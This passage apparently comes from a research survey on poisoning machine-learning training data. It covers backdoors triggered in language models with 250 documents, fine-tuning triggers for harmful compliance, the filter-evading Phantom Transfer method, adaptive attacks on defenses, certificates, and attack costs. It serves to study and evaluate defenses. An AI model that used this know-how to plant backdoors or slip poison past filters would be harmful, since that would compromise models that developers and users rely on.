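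The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was. An increase of 50 indicates clearly degraded text, and the successful attacks exceeded 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

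Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint saved halfway through its original training. The number of poisoned texts again mattered much more than their share of the data, but packing many poisoned texts into the same batches made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned texts, which would also explain why scattered poison works so well.

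The same pattern held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. If $n$ is the total and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples, the formula they fitted to the success rate is

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate when $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, though other formulas could fit the results about as well. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

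Later training can weaken these backdoors. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of the correct behavior cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. Souly and colleagues didn't put the 13-billion-weight models through the safety training that a commercial model would receive, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could compromise a finished product.

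### Damage to the model's general quality

For an indiscriminate attacker, who wants to make the whole model worse, the share of poison may matter more than the number of documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how random poison affects a model's ability to predict clean text. In their training runs, the relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed

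$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens and $a$ is not a whole number.

This is surprising because the paper proves that $a$ should be 2 if the training loss is smooth. A small share of poison then shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the increase should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

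Other exponents arise in a linear model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The chance that an example is larger than $t$ is $t^{-q}$, and the learner caps each example's effect at $\tau$. Capping clean examples causes an error proportional to $\tau^{-(q-1)}$, and the poison causes one proportional to $\varepsilon\tau$. These errors balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$. The damage grows with the square of the error, so at this cap it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

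This applies if there are many more examples than features. If the two numbers grow in proportion, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ instead. For $q = 3$, the exponents are 4/3 and 3/5, so removing 90% of the poison would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and fourfold in the second. A defender who doesn't know which case applies can't predict how much a partly effective filter would help.

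Halder and colleagues present the connection to real language models as a hypothesis, but their measurements show that both $C$ and $a$ increase with model size and change during training. This is consistent with a backdoor needing a nearly constant number of poisoned documents across model sizes, because random poison, unlike a backdoor, doesn't teach the model a specific response. But because $C$ and $a$ depend on model size, the general damage measured in a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

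### From a web comment to the training set

Poison on the web has to survive several rounds of selection before a model trains on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much would survive if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. The researchers replaced comments in saved copies of web pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through a standard processing pipeline.

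Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. But an attacker can skip pages without comment sections, and would then need only about 6,300 pages if every comment section accepted the posts.

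It is also uncertain whether 250 comments would work as well as 250 documents, because the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the poison that made false or biased claims kept its meaning, so poison that reads like normal text is more likely to survive it.

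Graf and colleagues then pre-trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on poison that favors one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison shifted the models' preferences by a similar amount at every size. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but models with 709 million weights or more kept less than 15%.

This experiment fixed the share of training data that was poisoned, so the largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. If only the amount of poison mattered, the largest model should have shifted more, unless the effect had already reached its maximum. The amount of clean data may therefore matter more when the poison teaches a vague preference than when it teaches a trigger.

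### Small changes in how the poison looks

In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants a fine-tuned model to mention a chosen word or topic whenever it does a certain task. For example, its poems might all mention Guatemala. The task itself sets off the behavior, so there is no separate trigger. The attacker adds 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. One language model writes the poisoned examples, and another scores how natural they look.

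Sun and colleagues tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights. In the main test, they tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the kind of word, how often it appeared in each example, and whether it was always the same word or any word from a category. The average success rate was 39%, but for 11 of the 12 models at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mentioning the word five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. Model size had no consistent effect.

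Luck probably explains part of the gap between the best version and the average, but the gap is large, and Sun and colleagues changed only a few simple features of the poison. An evaluator who tried only one version might have reported a much lower risk.

### Is optimization unnecessary?

The table shows the largest language model on which researchers have tried each approach.

| Attack | Source of the poison | Training stage | Largest language model |
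|---|---|---|---|
| Thrush and colleagues | Generator trained with metagradients through 96 steps | Continued training | GPT-2 |
| *Winter Soldier* | Gradient matching | Pre-training | 1.4 billion weights |
| Infusion | Influence estimates | – | No reliable effect |
| SAILS | Search guided by training runs | Fine-tuning | About 1 trillion weights |
| Souly and colleagues | Ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens | Pre-training | 13 billion weights |
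| Graf and colleagues | Written by hand | Pre-training | 1.3 billion weights |
| Sun and colleagues | Written by a language model | Fine-tuning | 32 billion weights |

The largest model poisoned in pre-training with simple poison has about nine times as many weights as the largest poisoned with optimized poison. One explanation is that attackers have little reason to optimize. Making 250 documents of gibberish takes almost no computation, and reducing the number to 50 would save an attacker very little work. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that even 125 Wikipedia edits made by a small group of volunteers with no malicious purpose measurably changed how language models behave on the edited topics.

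This argument is convincing for simple goals and undefended models, but much weaker when something limits the attacker. SAILS made fine-tuning attacks much stronger by choosing better examples, without increasing the amount of poison. In pre-training, 100 simple poisoned documents failed, and nobody appears to have tested whether 100 optimized ones would work. The results with simple poison therefore give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with a given number of documents.

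The difference matters most when judging a defense. Simple poison sometimes gets past filters, as in *Phantom Transfer*, but when a filter or later training removes it, the defense has succeeded only against a static attack. An adaptive attacker would include the later training in the inner problem and look for poison that survives it, which none of these pre-training studies did. The fading backdoors in Pythia and the fading preferences in Graf and colleagues' models are therefore weak evidence that safety training protects against an adaptive attacker.

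Attacks with subtler goals may also need better poison. Producing gibberish or switching to German is easy to learn and to measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior, such as taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more poisoned documents.

### Do small models predict large ones?

The answer seems to depend on what the experiment measures. For a simple trigger, the number of documents that worked at 600 million weights also worked at 13 billion. That is good evidence within this range, but training a model with $10^{26}$ operations takes about 5,000 times as much computation as training the largest of these. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens that include harmless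 poison. Researchers can use these models to study poisoning with more realistic amounts of data.

Results from small models don't reliably predict whether poison survives later training in larger ones. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect, while Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models kept their backdoors better. Both results may be right, because the backdoors in the earlier work had triggers and were introduced through fine-tuning.

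Optimized poison seems to transfer between small models of different sizes. Bouaziz and colleagues found that poison made with the 1.4-billion-weight model worked better on the 135-million-weight model than poison made with a model of the victim's size. An evaluator would need transfer in the opposite direction, from a small surrogate to a large victim.

That experiment is computationally feasible. Training a model with 600 million weights on 12 billion tokens takes about $4\times10^{19}$ operations, so a full metagradient attack with 50 updates would take $1\times10^{22}$ to $2\times10^{22}$, about the same as training the 13-billion-weight model once. By the same rule of thumb, Souly and colleagues used more than ten times that much computation to train their 72 models. An evaluator could optimize 100 documents on the small model, then train the 13-billion-weight model on them to see whether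 they work where 100 simple ones failed.

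## Have defenses survived only because stronger attacks were not run?

When an attack on a defended model seems to fail, the defense may really stop attacks of that kind, the attack may have been too weak to find poison that works, or the evaluator may have tested too few models to see it work. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart only by doing more work.

| Explanation | What the evaluator does next | Result that supports it |
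|---|---|---|
| Noisy measurement | Repeats the same attack on more targets and newly trained victims | The success rate moves far from the first estimate |
| Weak attack | Strengthens the attack without raising the poison budget | The success rate rises |
| Robust defense | Does both, then looks for a proof | Success stays low, and ideally a proof rules out anything higher |

Noise is the easiest explanation for a defense's survival to rule out. It is much harder to tell a weak attack from a robust defense, because if a stronger attack also fails, either explanation could still be correct. An evaluator can strengthen an attack with more computation or a better objective. If more computation stops helping, the attack may have reached the limit of what that objective can achieve, but a different objective might still work.

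Weak attacks have misled people before. Koh and colleagues broke filters that had stopped every earlier attack they tried, and an attack using the full metagradient cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, when the best previous attack had barely affected it. For language models, a better choice of prompts could turn a weak attack into a strong one. But none of these cases involved a deep network with a defense built into its training. Adversarial training is the best place to look for such a case.

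### A defense that trains on its own poison

Geiping and colleagues tested their defense in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* more thoroughly than most. In this defense, the victim turns about three quarters of each training batch into poison aimed at the remaining photos, then trains on the whole batch with the correct labels. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The three polytope and collision attacks make the network's internal features for the poisoned photos resemble or surround those for the target.

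| Attack | What the victim trains | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from random weights | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from random weights | 70% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | Whole network, pretrained | 80% | 8% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 0% |
| Convex polytope | Last layer only | 90% | 40% |

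Noise can't explain the result for gradient matching, which failed in all 20 trials. That puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 14%, far below 90%. The MetaPoison result is less precise, because its standard error matches one success in ten trials and the true rate could be as high as about 45%. The standard errors for convex polytope also imply ten trials, too few to be confident that the defense helped at all.

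For gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues found that the best adaptation was to train the attacker's surrogate with exactly the same defense and settings as the victim. They also tried applying the defense's own perturbations while making the poison, but this extra step, rather than the retraining, blocked the gradients and weakened the attack.

The attack's success also grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of poisoned photos, up to all 5,000 photos in a class. So the optimizer could produce working poison when the budget was large enough, which makes its failure at 1% better evidence for the defense than failure at every budget would have been.

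Even so, Geiping and colleagues optimized each poison set from only one starting point, mostly to save computation, whereas Witches' Brew had used eight. They also didn't retrain the surrogate on the current poison, a step that had made Sleeper Agent much stronger. They didn't adapt MetaPoison at all, though it is the only attack in the table that looks ahead through training steps. Instead, they downloaded poison that its creators had optimized against undefended networks.

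The missing experiments differ greatly in how much computation they need. The from-scratch runs took between one and four hours on one GPU with the defense, compared with 16 to 28 minutes without it. Retraining a surrogate four times would therefore take between 6 and 21 hours per target, or at most 18 days for 20 targets. A full bilevel attack with 100 outer steps, each equivalent to eight runs, would take between 39 and 141 GPU-days for one target and one seed, or two to eight GPU-years for 20 targets. It's understandable that nobody has run the full bilevel attack, but a small research group could run the surrogate-retraining experiment.

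The defense therefore looks robust against gradient matching from a single surrogate. Whether it would survive a bilevel attack is unknown.

Other defenses have had easier tests. Yang and colleagues, for instance, tested EPIC only on poison made without it.

The evidence for strong data augmentation has a similar gap. Geiping and colleagues show that two common augmentations, blending photos together and covering parts of them with grey squares, are special cases of their defense. They also tried pasting a patch from one photo into another. Against a backdoor triggered by a small Firefox logo, this cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 26% without slowing training. When the victim instead optimized the worst possible patch, training took six hours and the attack's success rate stayed at 80%. The attacker used a fixed logo and didn't adapt to either defense, so the 26% applies only to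 a static attack.

### When a better objective beats more computation

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to its inputs. For years, researchers thought it also stopped indiscriminate poisoning, provided that the victim trained against changes at least as large as the attacker's. They reasoned that most such poison adds faint, easily learned patterns, and that adversarial training teaches a network not to rely on patterns that small changes can destroy.

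Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, showed that confidence in adversarial training as a defense was misplaced. With attacker and defender each limited to changing pixel values by at most 8 levels, their attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.3 percentage points. That drop was seven times as large as the drop from earlier attacks, and about the same as the drop from discarding 83% of the training data.

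They changed the attack's objective so that the poison makes the features of different classes overlap, which makes the photos less useful for telling the classes apart. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One moves each photo's features away from the average of its own class, and the other moves them towards the average of the nearest other class. The attacker adversarially trains one reference network and makes all the poison against it, without a retraining loop, so the improvement came from a better objective rather than a larger search.

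A comparison in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It covers two poisoning attacks meant to lower *robust accuracy*, the share of photos the trained network still labels correctly when someone attacks its inputs. The earlier attack, which uses three nested optimizations, took 1,350 minutes to poison CIFAR-10 and cut robust accuracy from 47.0% to 33.1%. A simpler attack took 36 minutes and cut it to 32.8%, so the extra 22 hours of computation did not make the earlier attack stronger.

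The victim countered the simpler attack by training against changes of 14 levels instead of 8, which brought robust accuracy back to 48.6%. The attacker did not then adapt to this defense, so the test doesn't show whether it would keep working.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) compares newer attacks under adversarial training of different strengths. Each attack alters the training photos by at most 8 levels. The table shows the victim's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photos, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

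| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against 4 levels | Against 6 levels | Against 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| SEM, designed for adversarial training | 14.8% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | 92.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| MI-UE, the new attack | 10.0% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

MI-UE cuts accuracy almost in half when the model is trained against 6 levels, a defense that an evaluator who had only SEM would conclude gives complete protection. MI-UE pulls the features of each class's poisoned photos as close together as possible. Making the poison takes about 3.6 hours, 1.5 times as long as a standard method. With half that time, MI-UE still did more damage under ordinary training than any of the older attacks.

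Wen and colleagues' attack barely hurts ordinary training, so someone who developed attacks on undefended models would have discarded it, even though it was the best of the older attacks at 8 levels. An attacker who wants to beat a defense therefore has to measure success with that defense in place.

Two simpler defenses survived MI-UE. One compresses the photos as JPEGs before training and kept accuracy at 81.4%, compared with 82.7% on clean data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* suggests this kind of poison may be inherently weak against compression. But the poison wasn't optimized to survive compression, and the history of adversarial training is a good reason to wait for an attack that is before drawing that conclusion.

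None of this breaks Geiping and colleagues' defense. These attackers wanted to damage overall accuracy and could alter the whole training set, while the parrot attacker wants one wrong answer and can alter 1% of the set. The victim models also used ordinary adversarial training instead of training on poison.

### Private training

Differentially private training stopped most gradient-matching attacks but lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The poison seems to have been made without accounting for this defense, yet *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* describes gradient matching as already adapted to differential privacy. It also mentions the obvious next step of altering the gradients as the defense does while making the poison.

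A different attack, bullseye polytope, did much better, and Geiping and colleagues mention no adaptation to the noise. In their tests on victims who trained only the last layer, private training cut accuracy from 92% to 70%, but the attack still succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. With a checkerboard trigger, private training reduced a backdoor's success only from 70% to 50%, at a similar loss of accuracy. With the Firefox logo as the trigger, the backdoor succeeded more often with private training (94%) than without it (80%).

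The last-layer attacker has the advantage of knowing the exact features the victim uses, and the backdoor attacker has the advantage of changing 5% of the photos. But a victim who gave up 20 points of accuracy because of the gradient-matching result would get far less protection than expected against either attacker. Here, too, the stronger attack didn't need more computation.

### Eleven filters and one cheap idea

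*Phantom Transfer* is the clearest case of an attack that defeats defenses without optimizing through training. The attacker wants a language model to favor, for example, the United Kingdom. The attacker tells a second model, the teacher, to love the United Kingdom and to answer briefly, then has it answer ordinary prompts. The attacker deletes every answer that matches one of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini then rates each remaining answer three times for any trace of favoritism, and the attacker keeps only those that score zero every time.

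The remaining data looks like short, dull answers, such as "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API. Models trained on it still start naming the United Kingdom when asked for a favorite country.

The attack survived 11 defenses, though one appears to be a control that removes a random tenth of the data. Five were tested against only some versions of the attack. Some defenses were much stronger than a real defender could manage. In one, GPT-5.1-mini filtered the data after reading a full description of the attack and its target. In another, it rewrote every answer. The word-frequency and language-model filters did stop more conventional attacks, so they weren't simply broken.

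The attacker had already used the same model, with similar instructions, to discard suspicious answers. This takes little computation and turns the filter into a constraint, much as Koh and colleagues did by keeping their poison inside the accepted region. The attacker only has to run something like the filter and discard whatever fails, and doesn't need a gradient through it.

The threat model limits these results because, unless stated otherwise, the attacker wrote every answer in the training set. When researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker with 1% of the data might achieve little. Checks on the finished model also caught some of the attacks. The experiment shows that removing suspicious text can fail completely, but it provides little evidence about defenses that change how the model trains.

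This weakens the idea that defenses survive mainly because strong attacks take a lot of compute. Some survive because nobody has thought of the right low-compute attack. An evaluator with a lot of compute should therefore use some of it to try several different objectives instead of using it all on one long optimization.

### What a certificate can settle

A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated poison budget can change a prediction, or that none can do more than a stated amount of damage. The proof holds no matter how much computation the attacker uses.

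Suppose the victim splits the training data into 50 parts and trains a network on each, and 40 of them label the parrot a bird while 10 label it a dog. If each photo the attacker adds goes into only one part, it can change at most one vote. After 14 changed votes, "bird" still wins by 26 to 24. The prediction is therefore safe from any 14 added photos, whatever their content or labels, though even a unanimous vote would be safe from only 24.

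The certificate doesn't cover 500 photos, so an attack of that size may exist, but the attacker would still have to find photos that change the networks' votes. If the best known attack needs 400 photos, the smallest number that works is between 15 and 400. The wider this range, the less is known about how much poisoning the defense can withstand. Researchers can narrow it by finding attacks that need fewer photos or by proving that the defense withstands more.

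Private training also has a certificate, but it weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, changing $k$ training examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ (practical versions add a small extra term). If a clean model has a 0.1% chance of calling the parrot a dog and $\varepsilon = 1$, three poisoned photos can raise that chance to at most 2%, and five to at most 15%. From seven photos on, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. An attack with 500 photos is far past that point, so the certificate cannot support an experimental finding that the attack fails.

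### Looking for ground truth in small problems

Finding the best possible attack on a small model would show how far the usual attacks fall short. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) tries to do this for a classifier whose inner problem has exactly one solution. The attacker adds 5% to 20% more training points, with labels fixed in advance, and chooses their features to maximize the classifier's loss on the clean training data.

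Because training has a unique solution, the equation that holds at that solution can replace the training problem, which turns the bilevel problem into a single-level one without approximation. The only difficult parts left are products of two unknowns. A solver can then split the range of possible values into smaller and smaller boxes and calculate an upper limit on the damage any attack in each box could do. It stops when the damage from the best attack found equals the highest remaining limit.

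All 128 runs (four versions of the method on eight datasets, with four poison budgets each) hit the one-hour time limit without proving that an attack was optimal. The table shows results for four of the datasets with 5% poison. The gap is the difference between the upper bound and the loss of the best attack found, as a share of that loss.

| Task | Training examples | Features | Loss from the best attack | Upper bound | Gap |
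|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 205 | 9 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% |
| Spotting forged banknotes | 412 | 4 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% |
| Filtering spam | 1,380 | 57 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% |
| Predicting the stock market | 375 | 6 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4% |

For the cancer classifier, the worst possible attack could do anywhere from 0% to 62% more damage than the strongest attack found. The gap for the stock market classifier is small, but that is less impressive than it looks, since the classifier was right only 51% of the time before any poisoning.

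A gap can come from a weak attack or a loose bound. Costa and colleagues don't report how far ordinary attacks fall short, but their numbers suggest that a loose bound is the more common cause. They also ran a local search from five random starting points, which took less than a second on average for seven of the datasets. On the spam data it took between 8 and 68 seconds, and reached an average loss of about 908 with 5% poison and 998 with 20%. The hour-long searches reached 913 and 999 on one of the same five splits of the data, so they didn't find a much better attack, though one may exist.

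So attacks that need little compute may be close to the best possible on simple, undefended models, although nobody has proved it. That gives some reassurance about evaluations of linear classifiers, but not of deep networks, where the full metagradient did much better than earlier attacks. In the banknote example, an hour wasn't enough to determine how much damage an attacker could do by choosing only 84 numbers. The parrot attacker has to choose 1.5 million, and they have to work against a network whose training has no single solution.

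## Does a high attack cost count as protection?

If researchers haven't run a full bilevel attack on a defense because it would take months of GPU time, perhaps real attackers won't run it either. The computing time it requires would then be part of the protection, and evaluators would lose little by skipping the attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue against treating a defense as secure just because attacking it takes a lot of compute. Their paper concerns attacks on the inputs of language models, but the argument applies equally to poisoning. They assume an attacker with plenty of compute because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that computation can protect a system when breaking it would take more than current technology can deliver, but they don't count a defense as secure in that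 sense if a GPU cluster can break it in 24 hours.

On a chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, the 222-GPU-day attack uses at most $8\times10^{21}$ operations. Trying every 128-bit encryption key takes more than $10^{38}$ operations, which is over $10^{16}$ times as many.

The best argument that a high attack cost counts as protection is that attackers have limited budgets and other options. Someone who wants a parrot classified as a dog could instead bribe an employee, or give up. A defense therefore works if it makes poisoning more expensive than the alternatives, at least until the attack gets cheaper. In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues still listed effective poisoning of industrial-scale systems as an open problem, partly because bilevel attacks took so much computation.

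Delaying the attacker can also help more against poisoning than against codebreaking. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and wait for faster computers, but a poisoner has to finish before the victim collects the data. An attack that becomes feasible three years later is too late for that model, though it could still be used against the victim's next one.

Both arguments are sound, but the second requires measuring how much compute the attack takes. An evaluator who has run only a weak attack doesn't know whether the compute-intensive attack would succeed, or whether someone could find a successful attack that takes little compute.

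### Who can afford which attack?

Muhamed and colleagues price the small SAILS benchmark's 76 GPU-hours at $75 to $150, or about $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. The table applies that rate to several attacks from earlier sections. The results are rough because faster chips cost more to rent.

| Attack | GPU time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison, 500 photos | 6 hours | $6 to $12 |
| Full bilevel attack, one target, from the 222-GPU-day example | 22 days | $530 to $1,070 |
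| Full bilevel attack on the defense that trains on its own poison, one target and one seed | 39 to 141 days | $940 to $6,800 |
| The 222-GPU-day example, if undefended training takes an hour | 36 years | $320,000 to $640,000 |
| Metagradient attack on pre-training a model with 13 billion weights | 400 to 800 years | $3.5 million to $14 million |

Many individuals could pay for the first three. The fourth would require the budget of a company or a well-funded criminal group, and the last that of a government or a large business. If the victim model took $10^{26}$ operations to train, the metagradient attack would cost at least $17 billion, which does rule it out for now.

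The heavy computation an attack requires protects the victim only from that attack. An attacker who wants an undefended language model to produce gibberish can write 250 simple documents with almost no computation. Protection therefore depends on the least demanding attack that works, which can require far less computation than the most thorough one.

Prices also fall. If the cost of a fixed attack halves every $h$ years, a defense that makes the attack $F$ times as expensive delays it by

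$$h\,\log_2 F$$

years. With $h = 1$, an assumption chosen for simplicity, a tenfold increase buys 3.3 years. A better method can wipe out such a delay at once. Gradient matching took 4 GPU-hours for a task that would have taken MetaPoison an estimated 500 GPU-days, a 3,000-fold drop that equals more than 11 years of halving.

Tuning an attack to a particular defense takes skilled work as well as GPU time. AI agents that write and test attack code could make that work cheaper even if GPU prices stayed the same.

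### Attackers and defenders pay for different things

An evaluator needs an average over many targets, while an attacker may care about only one. That is why the attack in the second row of the table takes a tenth of the GPU time of the full 222-GPU-day evaluation. Even a low success rate may be enough for the attacker. If the poison works on 5% of victims and 20 independent victims train on it, there is a 64% chance that it works on at least one.

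But unlike an evaluator, a real attacker may have to guess the victim's architecture and defense, and may learn nothing until the victim deploys the model. An attack in a worst-case test can therefore take less computation than an outsider would need.

An attacker can also reuse poison. Huang and colleagues put their poisoned CIFAR-10 photos online so that others could test them on their own training programs. An attacker could post a poisoned dataset publicly in the same way. If 100 developers trained on it, the $6 to $12 spent making the photos would work out to 6 to 12 cents per victim. The saving shrinks if the victims use different defenses, because poison that gets past one filter may be caught by another.

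The defense slows every training run, whether or not anyone attacks. In the 222-GPU-day example, it adds nine minutes to each run and 288,000 GPU-minutes to the attack. Once the defense's users have trained 32,000 models between them, they have used as much extra compute as the defense adds to one attack. The defense also multiplies both sides' compute by the same factor of ten. With encryption, one extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key and barely affects the user. No known poisoning defense lets the victim increase the attacker's work with so little extra computation.

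Who commits first also matters. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) studies *malicious fine-tuning*, in which someone downloads a language model and trains it to comply with harmful requests. The defender commits to a defense before releasing the model, and the attacker then decides how long to train. In poisoning, the attacker often has to commit first. Once the poisoned photos are in a dataset, the attacker may be unable to change them, while the victim can still apply a filter that didn't exist when they were made. But if the victim always uses the same published defense, the attacker can prepare for it, and the victim loses the advantage of moving second.

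### Can robustness rest on computational hardness?

Cryptographers build systems that an attacker could break with unlimited computation but not with a realistic amount. Theorists have asked whether a learning algorithm could be robust in the same way, usually counting an attack as feasible if it runs in polynomial time.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that there are strong barriers to this in poisoning. Suppose the victim trains on $m$ independently drawn examples. Some clean training sets happen to be unlucky and produce a model that gets the parrot wrong. Let $\mu$ be the probability of this. Their attack raises it to any chosen level $\rho$ below 1 in polynomial time, and on average replaces at most

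$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

examples. Every replacement has its correct label and could have appeared in clean data.

The attack goes through the training set in order. At each example, it estimates the probability of an error on the parrot by repeatedly filling in the rest of the set at random and training on the result. If it finds a replacement that would raise the probability by at least a small threshold $\tau$, it makes the swap. It also swaps out any example that would lower the probability by $\tau$ or more. Each swap raises the probability by about $\tau$ compared with making no swap, and a probability can't exceed 1, so about $1/\tau$ swaps are enough. The examples it leaves alone have smaller effects, which mostly cancel out.

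The theorem covers every deterministic learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. A filter followed by training with a fixed seed is such an algorithm, so adding a defense doesn't by itself escape the result. As a practical threat, however, the attack is weak:

- **The poison budget can be huge.** To reach a 90% error probability on CIFAR-10, the formula allows about 7,700 replaced photos if $\mu$ is 10%. If $\mu$ is 1%, it allows more photos than the dataset contains. At that $\mu$, the bound drops to 1% of the data only with about 1.2 billion training examples.
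- **Polynomial time can still be hopelessly long.** The proven limit on the running time grows with $m^{12}$. For 50,000 photos, that is more than $10^{56}$ steps, even if a whole training run counts as one step. A better analysis might lower this limit.
- **The attacker has unusual access.** The attacker can inspect every training example and replace any of them. The proof also assumes that the same data always produce the same model, whereas a real victim can choose a new seed afterwards.

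In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) show that computational hardness can help against evasion. They start with any classifier that small changes to an input can fool and attach a digital signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if it is invalid. An attacker who alters an input must also forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. With unlimited computation, the attacker could try every possible signature.

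Garg and colleagues also build a problem for which the classifier must always answer. Computationally feasible attacks almost never fool it, while an attacker with unlimited computation can raise its error to at least 50%. Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions, any such gap between feasible and unlimited attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. But both constructions rely on signatures, which ordinary photos don't have. The researchers leave open whether hardness can protect natural tasks such as image classification.

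The two results are compatible because Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's proof requires independent training examples, while Garg and colleagues' defense uses the dependence between a photo and its signature. Victims could ask trusted photographers to sign training photos so that later tampering could be detected, but this wouldn't help if one of the photographers were the attacker.

Computational hardness might still protect a victim whose clean models almost never make the error. Attackers with unlimited computation can succeed when the probability of that error, $\mu$, is much smaller than the polynomial-time attack requires, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open how far feasible attacks could close that gap. Neither paper gives how much computation it takes to attack a particular network, so that has to be measured.

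### Measuring success at several budgets

A single success rate does not show how many resources the attacker used. A *cost curve* plots attack success against those resources, so a reader can see whether a defense stops an attack or only increases the resources it needs.

Zloczower and colleagues drew such curves for six defenses against malicious fine-tuning on four language models. They ran the same attack on defended and undefended models for 3,375 training steps at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.37. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

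One defense did resist the attack on one model, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.07. But before the attack began, the defended model scored 43% on general questions, compared with 66% for the undefended one. The test also covered a limited amount of training, so it doesn't rule out the attack succeeding after longer training.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, vary a different resource, the number of queries the attacker can make. *Distillation* means training a model on another model's answers, and the defense they test makes those answers less useful for training. The attacker had 5,231 different prompts and could make between one and four times that many queries. Against the three weakest settings of the defense, making twice as many queries as there were prompts almost restored the accuracy of the model trained on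 the answers. Similarly, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, found that attacks that hide instructions in a language model's input generally succeed more often when the attacker can add more text.

Libon and colleagues also suggest that a fair budget should reflect what the attacker could afford compared with the next-best alternative. They would give the attacker at least as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers despite the defense. For poisoning, a comparable minimum would be the total that victims spend on the defense, so an evaluator shouldn't call an attack too expensive if it costs less than that.

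### What slope would count as protection?

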